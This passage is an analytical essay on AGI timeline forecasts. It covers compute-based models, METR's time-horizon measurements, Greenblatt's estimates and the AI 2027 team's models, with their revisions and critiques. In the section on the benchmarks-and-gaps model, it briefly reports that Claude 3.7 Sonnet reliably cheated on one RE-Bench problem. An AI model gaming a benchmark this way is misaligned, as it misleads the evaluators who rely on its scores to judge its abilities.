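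GATE starts in 2025 and includes the newer data, so its date is, as expected, close to the re-run's. But Davidson's model also gave 2033 with the old growth rates and a much lower requirement. Two people could therefore agree on a date in the early 2030s even if their estimates of how hard AGI is to build differed by a factor of 100,000.

### The human brain as a yardstick

The main objection to these models is that nobody has measured how much computation AGI requires. Comparisons with biology allow an enormous range. *GATE* includes Cotra's estimate that a human brain performs about 10²⁴ FLOP in its first thirty years. PaLM's training took three times that, and PaLM was clearly not AGI. At the other extreme, Davidson gives a 4% chance that AGI would take more computation than the whole of evolution. Cotra's median of 10³⁵ FLOP is a judgement about how to weigh such comparisons, and the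 extra order of magnitude for AGI is also a judgement.

Davidson's results partly address the uncertainty about the compute requirement. Raising the requirement a millionfold, from 10³³ to 10³⁹, delays AGI by only 12 years. This is partly because the gap between useful AI and AGI also widens in those runs, so useful AI still arrives fairly early and speeds up the remaining progress. Forecasters can also spread probability over many values of the requirement, as Davidson does in his 10,000 runs. This shows the uncertainty, but the choice of spread is also a judgement.

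The AI Futures Project defends the method on its record, which it calls surprisingly good. Around 2000, the inventor Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, each used the brain's computing power to predict AGI in the late 2020s, when few people expected it so soon. The roboticist Hans Moravec had used the same approach in 1988 to predict 2010, then changed the date to 2040 in 1999. Moravec's first date passed without AGI, and the other dates are still in the future. The record suggests that computing power was a better guide than most, but it can't show whether the right compute estimate is 10³¹ or 10³⁶.

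The full takeoff model's code contains another, easily missed judgement, which is to calculate the thresholds for early automation from the requirement and the gap. With the best-guess settings, investment surges once a training run reaches about 5 × 10³⁰ FLOP, the "wake-up" threshold. If a user raises the requirement for the hardest tasks to 10³⁹ FLOP, and widens the gap to seven orders of magnitude to keep the 20% threshold where it was, the wake-up threshold falls to a tenth of its old value. The surge then comes about two and a half years earlier, even though the user has learned nothing new about easy tasks.

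Effective compute may be too simple a measure. It counts a technique that reduces the compute needed for an existing ability the same as a discovery that makes a new ability possible. Forecasts that use it also assume that a developer can always add more chips. *GATE* cites research showing that the time needed to move data between chips could severely limit training runs between 10²⁸ and 10³¹ FLOP. If the limit were 10³¹ FLOP, a requirement of 10³⁶ would call for algorithms 100,000 times as efficient as those of 2020. If efficiency doubled every year, that would take until about 2037, unless AI sped up the research or letting models think for longer made up the difference.

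The AI Futures Project's December 2025 model keeps effective compute but drops the comparison with the brain. It estimates how much computation full automation of coding will take by extending the trend in METR's time horizons, because the project considers the performance of actual AI systems better evidence now than biology.

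## What date follows from the growing length of tasks AI can complete?

METR introduced the time horizon in March 2025 and found that the horizons of the best AI systems had doubled about every seven months since 2019. At that pace, AI would have an even chance of completing a month-long software task in the second half of 2029. At the faster pace seen since 2024, it would reach that point in 2027. Measurements from 2026 fit the faster pace better.

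### How METR measures a time horizon

The measurement needs tasks that range from trivial to very hard. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, used 170 tasks, nearly all from three sets:

- 66 single steps of software work that take a person between 1 and 30 seconds, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script.
- 97 tasks from a collection called HCAST, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, which take between a minute and 30 hours.
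- Seven machine learning research problems from a benchmark called RE-Bench, each rated at eight hours.

One 56-minute task is to work out from examples how to convert data from one format to another, then write a program that does it. An eight-hour task is to speed up a tool for testing trading strategies by a factor of 30. A program scores every task.

METR paid professionals with about five years' experience to attempt the tasks. They made over 800 attempts, totalling 2,529 hours. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, a kind of average that one very slow attempt doesn't distort much. Only 286 of the 558 attempts at the two harder sets succeeded, and the failures don't count towards the length. For 21 tasks, the researchers had to estimate the time.

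Each AI system then tries each task about eight times. METR fits a logistic curve to the results:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(ln h − ln t)))

- p is the chance that the AI completes the task.
- t is the task's length for a person.
- h is the AI's 50% time horizon.
- β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

Fitting the curve gives the h and β that best match the AI's successes and failures. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and p is 50%. The 80% horizon is the task length at which p is 80% on the same curve, which is h divided by 4^(1/β).

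*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), the original version of the study, gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, a 50% horizon of around 50 minutes. The model's 80% horizon was about 15 minutes, which implies a β of roughly 1.15. On that curve, the model has a 20% chance of completing a task of 2 hours 47 minutes and about a 7% chance of completing an eight-hour task.

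The 50% chance here is an average across tasks, and the chance of success on a single task can be much higher or lower. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a results page that the organisation keeps up to date, gives the example of GPT-5 on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours. GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

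The 50% horizon rose from two seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3 in April 2025. A straight line fitted to the logarithms of the horizons gives a doubling time of 207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240. The 80% horizons were four to six times shorter but doubled at almost the same rate. METR trusts the growth rate more than any single horizon, because a set of tasks that happens to be easy for AI raises every model's horizon together.

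Growth may have been faster from 2024 onward. The 2024 models alone give a doubling time of 143 days, and o3 was clearly above the long-run trend. But METR had only seven leading models from 2024 and early 2025, too few for much confidence in a separate trend.

### From 50 minutes to a month

A working month is about 167 hours, or 10,020 minutes. That is 200 times as long as 50 minutes, or about 7.6 doublings. The table counts forward from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's release.

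| Success rate | Starting horizon | Doublings needed | Date at 7 months each | Date at 4 months each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50 minutes | 7.6 | August 2029 | September 2027 |
| 80% | 15 minutes | 9.4 | August 2030 | April 2028 |

Kwa and colleagues get nearly the same answer from the whole trend line, with a central estimate of mid-2029 for the 50% horizon. Their 80% interval starts in mid-2028 and ends in mid-2031 in one passage but mid-2030 in another. The earlier end date fits better with the width of about two years that they also state. Using the 2024–2025 trend, they put half the probability in late 2026 and 2027.

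The interval is narrow because it covers only noise in the data and choices of method. It leaves out the chance that the trend changes or that the tasks are a poor guide to real work, which METR considers the larger part of the uncertainty.

The date depends much more on the doubling time than on the starting point. Adding one month to the doubling time delays the one-month horizon by 7.6 months. If every horizon were half as long as METR estimates, the delay would be one doubling, or seven months on the slower trend. A tenfold error would delay the date by only about two years. Starting from o3's 110 minutes also changes the date somewhat, to early 2029 on the slow trend and mid-2027 on the fast one, because o3 was already ahead of the trend line.

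### Exponential or faster

These calculations assume exponential growth, in which every doubling takes the same amount of time. Growth could instead be superexponential, with each doubling taking less time than the one before. The AI Futures Project's *Beyond The Last Horizon* argues for this by comparing AI with people. Someone who can't finish a hard task in an hour will often finish it in a day, but extra time doesn't help an AI much once a task is beyond its horizon. People manage long projects by planning, remembering and breaking the work into stages, and these skills work for projects of almost any length. As an AI acquired them, it might need many new abilities to get from one-second tasks to one-day tasks, but few to get from one-year tasks to one-century tasks.

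Suppose, for illustration, that the first doubling takes seven months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. The one-month horizon then arrives in May 2028 instead of August 2029. Infinitely many doublings would take a total of 70 months, so the horizon becomes infinite at the end of 2030. The choice of target also matters less, because raising it from a month of work to a year adds ten months to this forecast, compared with 25 months to the exponential one.

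METR found that an exponential curve fitted the time horizons of models up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a fixed date. The trend could still bend later, and METR itself accepts that an AGI could have an infinite horizon.

AI's help with AI research could also shorten the doubling time. According to Lifland and colleagues, METR estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate, though METR would not be surprised by a multiple as low as 1.3 or as high as 3. It guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Such an acceleration would bend the curve upwards even if long tasks required as many new skills as the AI Futures Project's critics suppose.

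### A month of software work is not AGI

METR chose one month partly because new employees begin to be useful after about that long. An AI that could work for a month might pick up the same background knowledge as a new employee. METR also based the choice on a definition by the AI researcher Richard Ngo, who calls a system a "one-month AGI" if it outperforms most people who have relevant knowledge and a month for the task. Such a system would be better than people at writing large applications, founding start-ups and making scientific discoveries.

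Ngo's definition covers every kind of intellectual task, but METR's tasks are almost all software and research engineering. Kwa and colleagues say that their forecast isn't for a one-month AGI. METR later found similar exponential trends in other fields, but from very different starting points, and expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. A tenfold difference is 3.3 doublings, which take nearly two years on the slow trend. An AI could therefore have a one-month horizon in programming years before it had one in some other kind of office work.

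The success rate also matters. An employee who failed at half of all month-long projects would need a lot of supervision, and nobody would know which projects had failed until the month was over. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because measuring them would take many more tasks, including very short ones. Even for coding alone, a one-month horizon may be the wrong target. *AI 2027* includes widely differing forecasts of the horizon that a superhuman coder needs.

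### Greenblatt's 96-day doublings

Ryan Greenblatt, who works on AI safety, made a more demanding version of the calculation in Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), which considered when AI could fully automate AI research and development. Greenblatt expected automation to start speeding up that research substantially once AI could do month-long tasks with 80% success, and asked what would have to happen for AI to reach that level by the start of 2028.

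The answer was a doubling every 96 days on average, about twice as fast as the long-run trend. A rough calculation gives a similar figure. GPT-5, released on 7 August 2025, had an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, according to METR's evaluation as cited in *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025). A working month is 400 times as long, or 8.6 doublings away. To reach it by the start of 2028, 877 days after GPT-5's release, each doubling could take no more than about 101 days.

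Greenblatt expected a doubling time of 170 days instead. By Greenblatt's count, it had been around 210 days historically, 185 in 2024 and 135 in 2025, but the speed-up in 2025 might have been a single jump when o3 came out. At 170 days per doubling, AI would reach 80% success on month-long tasks in about August 2029. Greenblatt gave only about a 25% chance of this happening by the start of 2028.

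Greenblatt's median estimate for the time from that horizon to full automation of research engineering was about two years, even with AI's help. Automating the rest of AI research, including the choice of what to study, would take perhaps another three to eighteen months. Adding these times to August 2029 gives a date between late 2031 and early 2033.

Greenblatt had forecast earlier dates at the start of 2025. He thought much faster progress was plausible that year and that horizons might reach eight hours by August, but they reached only a little over two. He then lowered his estimate of the chance of full automation by the start of 2029 from about 25% to 15%, but lowered the chance by the start of 2033 only from 50% to 45%. Steady progress had made the earliest dates less likely, but it had also made a long extrapolation somewhat more believable.

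Greenblatt's largest disagreements with Daniel Kokotajlo were about this gap and the shape of the curve. Kokotajlo gave about a 35% chance that superexponential growth would halve Greenblatt's 170-day doubling time before AI could complete month-long tasks. Greenblatt gave 10% or 15%, reasoning that people seem to need different skills for projects of several months than for a day's or a week's work, and that AI would probably acquire those skills later.

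### Do the tasks resemble real work?

METR's tasks are unusually clean. They come with full instructions, and a program can check the result, whereas real work often involves other people, changing circumstances and goals that are hard to score. Kwa and colleagues rated their longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness" and found that AI did worse on messier tasks than on cleaner ones that took people equally long. However, success rates rose about as fast on the messier half as on the cleaner half. If that also holds for work outside the test, using clean tasks makes the measured horizons too long but leaves the doubling time about right.

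This is a reasonable defence, but even the messier half of a set of automatically scored tasks is fairly clean. METR later found that AI did substantially worse when people judged its output as a whole than when a program checked it.

METR also timed people who knew little about the projects they worked on. On a small set of real problems in METR's own code, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. The AI systems succeeded as often as the contractors' times predicted, but less often than the staff's times predicted. METR replies that a two-hour horizon should be read as two hours of a new hire's or freelancer's time, and that it designs its tasks to give the person and the AI the same information.

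But a company that wants to replace its experienced engineers needs AI that can match them. If contractors also took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers on month-long projects, a month of a maintainer's work would be 2.3 to 4.2 doublings further away than a month of a contractor's. On the seven-month trend, the date would move from August 2029 to between the end of 2030 and early 2032.

The writer Ramez Naam (2026) makes the strongest version of this complaint in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, using data from inside AI companies. Naam compared the horizons that OpenAI and Google found on their own research work with estimates of what METR's test would show for the same models. Naam inferred these estimates from the models' scores on an index of other benchmarks. At 80% success, they were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. A constant 33-fold gap would delay every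 date by five doublings, or 20 months at the fast pace. But Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than the extrapolations between June and October 2026. If that holds beyond four months at one company, the doubling time is wrong for real work too, and METR's defence on messiness fails where it matters most.

The human times are a smaller problem. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, re-ran the analysis without treating them as exact. Counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would change them by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. It remains untested whether METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people. If it did, the long tasks are longer than their recorded times suggest, and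 the trend is steeper.

### The revised tasks and the results of 2026

By late 2025 the best models could do most of METR's tasks, and the upper end of the scale depended on the few long ones. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) raised the total from 170 tasks to 228, and the number that take people eight hours or more from only 14 to 31. METR had measured human completion times for just five of those 31 and estimated the rest.

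The new task set left the overall doubling time at 196 days but made recent growth look faster. The estimated doubling time fell from 165 days to 131 for the period since 2023, and from 109 days to 89 for the period since 2024. Growth looked faster partly because the new set lowered the estimates for older models. The estimated horizon of the November 2023 version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6, while GPT-5's rose from 138 minutes to 214. METR thinks the new tasks come from a slightly different range of difficulty, which means the trend depends somewhat on the choice of tasks.

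Claude 3.7 Sonnet's figure barely changed, from 56 minutes to 60, so it can still serve as a starting point. The table compares both extrapolations from it with METR's measurements, as task lengths in hours at 50% success. Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, reported the last measurement in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026).

| Model | Released | 7-month doublings | 4-month doublings | Measured (95% interval) |
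|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | April 2025 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 2.0 (1.2–3.4) |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 1.7 | 2.6 | 3.6 (2.0–8.0) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 2.4 | 4.8 | 5.3 (2.8–12) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 3.1 | 7.2 | 12 (5.3–66) |

The seven-month line is too low in every row, and for the last three models it is below the whole interval. The four-month line is inside the interval each time, though always on the low side. These rows are weaker evidence than four independent tests because all the models were tested on the same tasks. In March 2026, after publishing the first three figures, METR corrected a mistake in its calculations. Cotra's figure for Opus 4.5 after the correction was still about five hours.

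A tenfold increase in task length also may not always mean the same increase in difficulty. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, a statistical analysis of the 228 tasks, Fithian (2026) found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. Extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours. METR gives GPT-4o, from May 2024, a horizon of about 6 minutes, so the leading models passed through most of this easier range in 2024. That could explain part of that year's speed-up, but it can't explain the growth from one hour to twelve between February 2025 and February 2026, when the horizon doubled about every three months.

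Starting from Opus 4.6, task length must double 3.8 times to reach one month. Doubling every four months would reach it in May 2027. Doubling every seven months, the old pace, would reach it in April 2028, still more than a year before the original date.

The same results make Greenblatt's 96-day condition look easier to meet than it did in August 2025, because 50% horizons had been doubling every 89 days since 2024. However, the condition concerns 80% horizons, which would have to keep growing as fast as 50% horizons, as they did up to 2025. The change of tasks also makes the comparison look more favorable than it should. From GPT-5's revised horizon, Greenblatt's expected 170-day doublings would have given about seven and a half hours by February 2026, which is within the interval for Opus 4.6. The data are good enough to reject a doubling time of seven months, but they can't reliably distinguish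 three months from five and a half.

More recent models have made this harder. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. METR had already concluded in its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) that it needed much longer tasks. Without them, a model with a 20-hour horizon and one with a 60-hour horizon could get much the same result.

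In November 2026, METR published a larger test that added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) describe it in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities were still growing exponentially, but the models were weaker at tasks that call for judgement than at coding. METR asked the models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

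The likely reason is that developers train models on problems with answers that a computer can check, which works well for code and mathematics but poorly for choosing a research direction. The 2027 date is therefore best supported for month-long programming tasks with a clear test of success. METR has only begun to collect results for work that depends on judgement, and there is no comparable trend to extend.

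## How did the AI 2027 authors reach their dates, and why did the dates move?

Two models published with *AI 2027* put the arrival of a superhuman coder in 2027 or 2028. Eli Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic, who built them, gave later final dates of 2030 and 2028 respectively. The AI Futures Project's dates moved later during 2025, largely because the group changed how it modelled AI's help with AI research. The dates moved earlier again in 2026 as new measurements came in. By November 2026 the group thought AI would probably make human AI researchers obsolete in 2027.

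### Where the scenario's year came from

In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland explains that the scenario's timeline matched Daniel Kokotajlo's median when the writing began. Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote the story one period at a time, first up to mid-2025 and then on to an ending, then scrapped the draft and repeated the process. They used the two models to check the year 2027, not to produce it, and both models made it one of the most likely years for a superhuman coder (SC).

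Writing a forecast by always picking the most likely next event tends to produce early dates. Suppose a story has five steps, each of which most likely takes four months but takes seven on average, because a few things could go badly wrong. The story written this way would last 20 months, while the average wait would be 35.

### The first model: extending the time horizon

Lifland and Jurkovic started from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% time horizon of 15 minutes and asked how long the horizon would have to be for a superhuman coder. Lifland estimated six months of real work, as timed by the best people with strong incentives. METR's tasks and timings are different, so he converted this to ten years on METR's scale, with an 80% interval from one month to 1,200 years. Jurkovic's median was a month and a half.

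Lifland and Jurkovic both took 4.5 months as the current doubling time, a compromise between METR's long-run figure of seven months and faster recent trends. Lifland gave a 45% chance that doublings would keep taking the same time, 45% that each would take 10% less time than the one before, and 10% that each would take 10% more. Jurkovic gave these outcomes 50%, 40% and 10%.

Counting a working year as 2,000 hours, Lifland's requirement is about 16 doublings away and Jurkovic's about 10. Simple arithmetic from March 2025 then gives these dates:

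| Pace of doubling | Lifland's requirement | Jurkovic's requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Each doubling 10% shorter | April 2028 | August 2027 |
| Constant | April 2031 | December 2028 |
| Each doubling 10% longer | March 2039 | February 2031 |

The model adds about four months to its forecast for the time needed to make the AI fast and cheap enough to count as a superhuman coder (SC), and subtracts about one month because companies have better AI systems internally than the ones they release.

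The simulation's published median was 2027 for both forecasters, earlier than anything in Lifland's column. The simulation varies all the inputs at once, so its median needn't match the result for typical values. But much of the difference probably comes from the table leaving out an important part of the model, which is that AI speeds up AI research before it can do all the coding.

### The second model: benchmarks and gaps

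The other model starts from RE-Bench, the set of machine learning research problems that METR also used in its time-horizon study. Lifland and Jurkovic kept five of the seven problems, dropping one because a model could succeed by luck and another because Claude 3.7 Sonnet reliably cheated at it.

The median person scored 0.12 on the benchmark after two hours and 0.66 after eight. The best AI, allowed several attempts, scored about 0.6. Lifland and Jurkovic counted the benchmark as saturated at a score of 1.5, which is better than about 95% of human attempts and roughly the level of the best person on each problem. An S-shaped curve fitted to past record scores reached 1.5 in 2026.

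An AI that does well on RE-Bench can't necessarily replace an engineer, because the benchmark's problems are short, self-contained and automatically scored. The model therefore includes a list of what is missing and an estimate of how many months of progress, at the pace of 2024, each item would take. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, supplied a third set of estimates. The table gives the medians in months.

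| What the AI still has to learn | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Month-long tasks at 80% success | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Large, complex codebases | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Work from a vague description, without tests | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Several connected projects at once | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Skills specific to AI companies | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Enough speed at a low enough cost | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
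| Anything the forecasters had missed | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |
| Simple total | 42.5 | 32.6 | 74.6 |

Lifland and Jurkovic had reasonable data on two of the seven items (long tasks, and speed and cost) and say they estimated the other five much less rigorously. Lifland and FutureSearch differ by little more than a month in total on the first two, and the other five account for nearly all of the 32 months between them. They mostly disagreed about how much harder real engineering is than a well-defined test, so trends in AI progress can't show which of them was right.

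The calendar time is shorter than these totals because AI speeds up the research. The model accounts for this with a "progress multiplier", the ratio of the current pace of progress to the pace without AI's help. The multiplier starts low and is much higher when the SC arrives.

### The dates in April and May 2025

The table shows the median dates for an SC, with 80% intervals in brackets.

| Forecast | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
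|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizon, April | 2027 (2025–2039) | 2027 (2025–2033) | – |
| Benchmarks and gaps, April | 2028 (2025–after 2050) | 2027 (2025–2044) | 2032 (2026–after 2050) |
| All things considered, April | 2030 (2026–after 2050) | 2028 (2026–2040) | 2033 (2027–after 2050) |
| Time horizon, May | 2029 (2026–2052) | – | – |
| Benchmarks and gaps, May | 2030 (2026–2095) | – | – |

The all-things-considered dates also allow for geopolitics and the state of the economy, and all three are later than the models' dates.

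In early May, Lifland revised both models after feedback from readers. The median moved about 18 months later in the time-horizon model and 15 months later in the other. Within five weeks, the models had moved most of the way to the date Lifland had already given as his own view. This reflects well on his judgement but not on the April models, whose dates had seemed to support the scenario's year.

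### titotal's critique and the coding error

In June 2025 a physicist writing as titotal published a long critique of both models on LessWrong. titotal objected in part to the assumption that each doubling takes 10% less time than the last. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the horizon becomes infinite in December 2028, regardless of the forecaster's other assumptions. Raising Lifland's requirement from ten years to 1,200 years delays the SC by just four months. If the best AI of March 2025 could do only one-second tasks, the delay would be about five months. titotal argued that a model so insensitive to its starting point wasn't really extrapolating from METR's data, and that the curves fitted the historical data poorly.

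titotal also pointed out that the S-shaped curve for RE-Bench did not feed into the simulation. The simulation used the forecasters' own estimates of the saturation date, and Lifland's 80% interval for it ran from September 2025 to January 2031, much wider than the curve suggested. A reader could easily have taken the curve for the source of the forecast.

Another complaint was that the team had shared a graph of rising time horizons that didn't come from the model. The team conceded this. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) call the graphed curve erroneous in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, and the error was large. By early 2026, METR's measured horizons were growing at 0.66 times the pace of the graphed curve, but at 1.04 times the pace of a central run of the April model that reaches an SC on the scenario's schedule.

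In December 2025 Lifland and Jurkovic added a note about an error in the progress multiplier. Let a be the multiplier today, b the multiplier when the SC arrives, and x the fraction of the way there. They had meant to use

m = 1 + (a − 1) × ((b − 1)/(a − 1))^x

but the code contained

m = a × (b/a)^x

The intended formula makes only the speed added by AI grow exponentially, but the code made the total speed grow exponentially. In their example, progress is 1.1 times as fast as without AI at the start and 8.5 times as fast when the superhuman coder (SC) arrives. Halfway to the SC, it should have been 1.87 times as fast, but the code made it 3.06 times as fast. Lifland's 42.5 months of missing progress, measured at the speed without AI, would then take about 16 months under the code and 22 under the intended formula. Lifland and Jurkovic estimated that the error made the median in the full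 simulation about nine months earlier.

The team kept its general approach and still considered accelerating horizons plausible. In a disclaimer added in December, it admitted that the forecast "relies substantially on intuitive judgment" and argued that this was justified because there isn't enough evidence to extrapolate conclusively.

I think this defence is partly fair, because a forecaster who refused to guess about the missing skills could not have given a date. But it doesn't answer titotal's point about the 10% rule. Lifland gave that rule a 45% chance, and at the median doubling time it guaranteed an arrival before 2029. So a large part of the early probability came from a judgement about the shape of a curve, and the many pages of other estimates made little difference to that part.

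### The AI Futures Model

The group replaced both models in December 2025 with the AI Futures Model, which calculates AI's contribution to research instead of drawing a curve between two guesses. It works roughly like this:

1. The leading company's effective compute determines how capable its AI is.
2. The trend in METR's time horizons, along with a guess at the horizon that full automation of coding requires, sets the effective compute needed for an automated coder (AC).
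3. Before that point, AI does a growing share of the coding. More coding labour lets the company run more experiments, but only as far as it has chips to run them on.
4. AI also improves at research taste, meaning the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them.
5. The number of experiments and the quality of the taste behind them determine how fast software improves, with diminishing returns. Better software raises effective compute, and the cycle repeats.

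This model is slower in its early years because it accounts for the limited supply of chips. If AI doubles the speed of a company's programmers but the company has no more chips than before, the programmers soon have to wait for experiments to finish, and progress speeds up by much less than a factor of two. The April models left out this limit, and their multiplier was too high, which made AI's help arrive even sooner.

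The AI Futures Project's new model put full coding automation about three to five years later than its old models had. The group said a major reason was that it had become less optimistic about how much AI would speed up research before full automation. This change of view mattered more than new data. The grading of METR's horizons fits that explanation, because they were growing about as fast as in the April model's central run.

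News coverage made the change in the forecasters' own dates look bigger than it was. According to the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*, the team had moved autonomous coding from 2027 to the early 2030s and now expected superintelligence in 2034. That compares the year in the scenario with a new median forecast. Lifland's own median for coding had moved from 2030 to early 2032, though the first date was for a superhuman coder (SC) and the second for the slightly easier automated coder (AC). Kokotajlo wrote on X that things were going "somewhat slower" than the scenario and that the team's timelines were now "a bit longer still".

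The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* lists the models' outputs separately from the forecasters' final views. It also separates the median date across many simulated runs from the date the model gives when every input is set to its median, because the two can differ significantly.

Lifland still used a lot of judgement to set his final dates in January 2026. He put the AC about a year and a half later than the model's date, to allow for undiscovered mistakes. But he put TED-AI, the level closest to AGI, a year and a half earlier than the model's date, because the model leaves out AI's help with designing chips and automating the wider economy. The adjustments cut the time between the two milestones from about six years to three.

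### The spring and summer of 2026

By April 2026 Kokotajlo's median for the AC had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. This time the cause was mostly data. METR had revised its tasks, and new models such as Claude Opus 4.6 continued the fast trend that began in 2024. Both had been using a doubling time of 5.5 months, which Kokotajlo shortened to 4 and Lifland to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered the 80% horizon that an AC requires from three years to one, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

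The doubling time probably mattered more. Going from a horizon of one hour to one of three working years takes 12.6 doublings. Shortening each doubling from 5.5 months to 4 brings the date forward by 19 months, and lowering the required horizon to one working year brings it forward by another six. The real model has feedback that complicates these figures, but they show why the forecasters pay so much attention to a month or two of doubling time. When a reader asked why Kokotajlo's and Lifland's dates differed, the AI Futures Project first listed the half-month difference between their doubling times. By the same arithmetic, that difference accounts for only about six months of the two-year gap between their dates.

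Basing the AC date on time horizons still had a weakness that more data couldn't fix. Nobody knows what horizon an AC needs, or whether any finite horizon would be enough, so in August 2026 the group added two other ways to set the threshold.

Its favourite is coding uplift, the number of times faster AI makes a company's software engineers. An uplift of 1 means no help at all, so the group extrapolates uplift minus 1. If U is the uplift today, A the uplift at which the AC arrives and D the doubling time of the extra speed, the wait is

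D × log₂((A − 1)/(U − 1))

Kokotajlo's medians were an uplift of 2 today, an uplift of 20 when the AC arrives, and a doubling time of five months. These put the AC 21 months away, in May 2028. The result depends heavily on today's uplift, which is hard to measure. In an April 2026 survey, Anthropic's employees reported an average of 4, which would bring the date forward to September 2027. Kokotajlo's rough lower bound was 1.04, from a METR study whose participants may have been the developers with the least to gain from AI. At that value, the AC wouldn't arrive until spring 2030.

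The doubling time is also uncertain. In Anthropic's surveys, employees' estimates of how much AI sped up their work rose from 1.25 times to 4 times in seven months, so the extra speed doubled every two months. The group lengthened this to about three and a half months because Claude Mythos Preview was ahead of Anthropic's usual trend, and Kokotajlo lengthened it again out of respect for colleagues who expected slower growth. Employees may overestimate how much AI helps them. The growth rate is still informative if the overestimate is constant, but it would be too high if enthusiasm had grown along with the models.

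The other new method uses the revenue of the leading AI developer. Revenue had grown tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined score from many benchmarks, and the index was rising by about 15 points a year. The forecasters guess how much revenue a company would have when it first achieved an AC, then extend the trend to see when revenue would reach that level. Revenue is easy to observe but only loosely tied to coding. It also depends on prices and on how many chips the company uses to serve customers rather than train models.

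Each forecaster chose their own weights for the three methods, and all gave uplift the most weight. The overall dates moved only slightly earlier, and Kokotajlo was somewhat more confident because the methods agreed closely. Brendan Halstead, who joined the forecasts that summer, trusted the model less and cut its 70% chance of an AC by January 2030 to 60% to allow for unknown problems.

The August version also corrected an assumption about takeoff. In earlier versions, a company benefited from better algorithms immediately, but a new algorithm usually helps only after the company has trained a new model with it. Adding that delay lowered the forecast's probability of a very fast takeoff.

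### How close was the scenario to events?

*AI 2027* makes many specific predictions, so the group can measure actual progress against the scenario. Lifland and Kokotajlo give each quantitative prediction a pace multiplier. A value of 1 means that events kept up with the scenario, and 0.5 means that they moved half as fast. They then average within categories so that a category with many predictions doesn't dominate.

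For 2025 the result was about 65%. Averaging over individual predictions instead gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, but Lifland and Kokotajlo considered that a worse measure. The categories varied widely:

- On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, the scenario had scores rising from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The best actual score was 74.5%.
- OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, against a prediction of $18 billion.
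- A leading company's valuation reached $500 billion in October 2025 instead of June.
- AI's contribution to software research was far behind, mainly because the group had lowered its estimate of what that contribution was at the start.

Most of the qualitative predictions were accurate. For example, AI 2027 correctly predicted that AI agents for personal errands would struggle to find users in 2025, while coding agents would become popular. By mid-2026 one prediction was clearly wrong, since China had not merged its AI projects into a national effort as it does in the story.

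By August 2026 the group's estimate was 70–90%, depending on the metrics and the method of averaging. I don't think all of the increase reflects faster progress, because the group had removed some older predictions from the calculation, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores, and the SWE-bench prediction was one of the scenario's least accurate.

Stretching the scenario to fit a slower pace gives later dates. At 65% of the scenario's pace, the takeoff from full coding automation to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029, instead of taking place within 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo moved this to between mid-2028 and mid-2030 because they expected computing power and research staff to grow more slowly later on. In August Kokotajlo stretched the scenario without that adjustment. The AC would then arrive in mid-2027 at 75% of the scenario's pace, and in early 2028 at 60%. He gave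 this only a little weight and moved his final date one month earlier.

Ramez Naam thinks the scenario did much worse than this. He says that, at 80% success, its task lengths were 111 times those OpenAI found on its own research work, and 114 times Google's. This gap doesn't appear in the grading because the grading compares the scenario with METR's tests.

The April 2025 model did allow for part of it. Lifland converted six months of real work into ten years on METR's scale, a factor of 20. Replacing 20 with the 33 that Naam found for current models at OpenAI would add less than one doubling, or about three months. Naam's figures therefore undermine the scenario's graph more than they undermine the model. The exception is the slow growth of OpenAI's internal horizon, because the model assumes a constant factor.

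### Back to 2027

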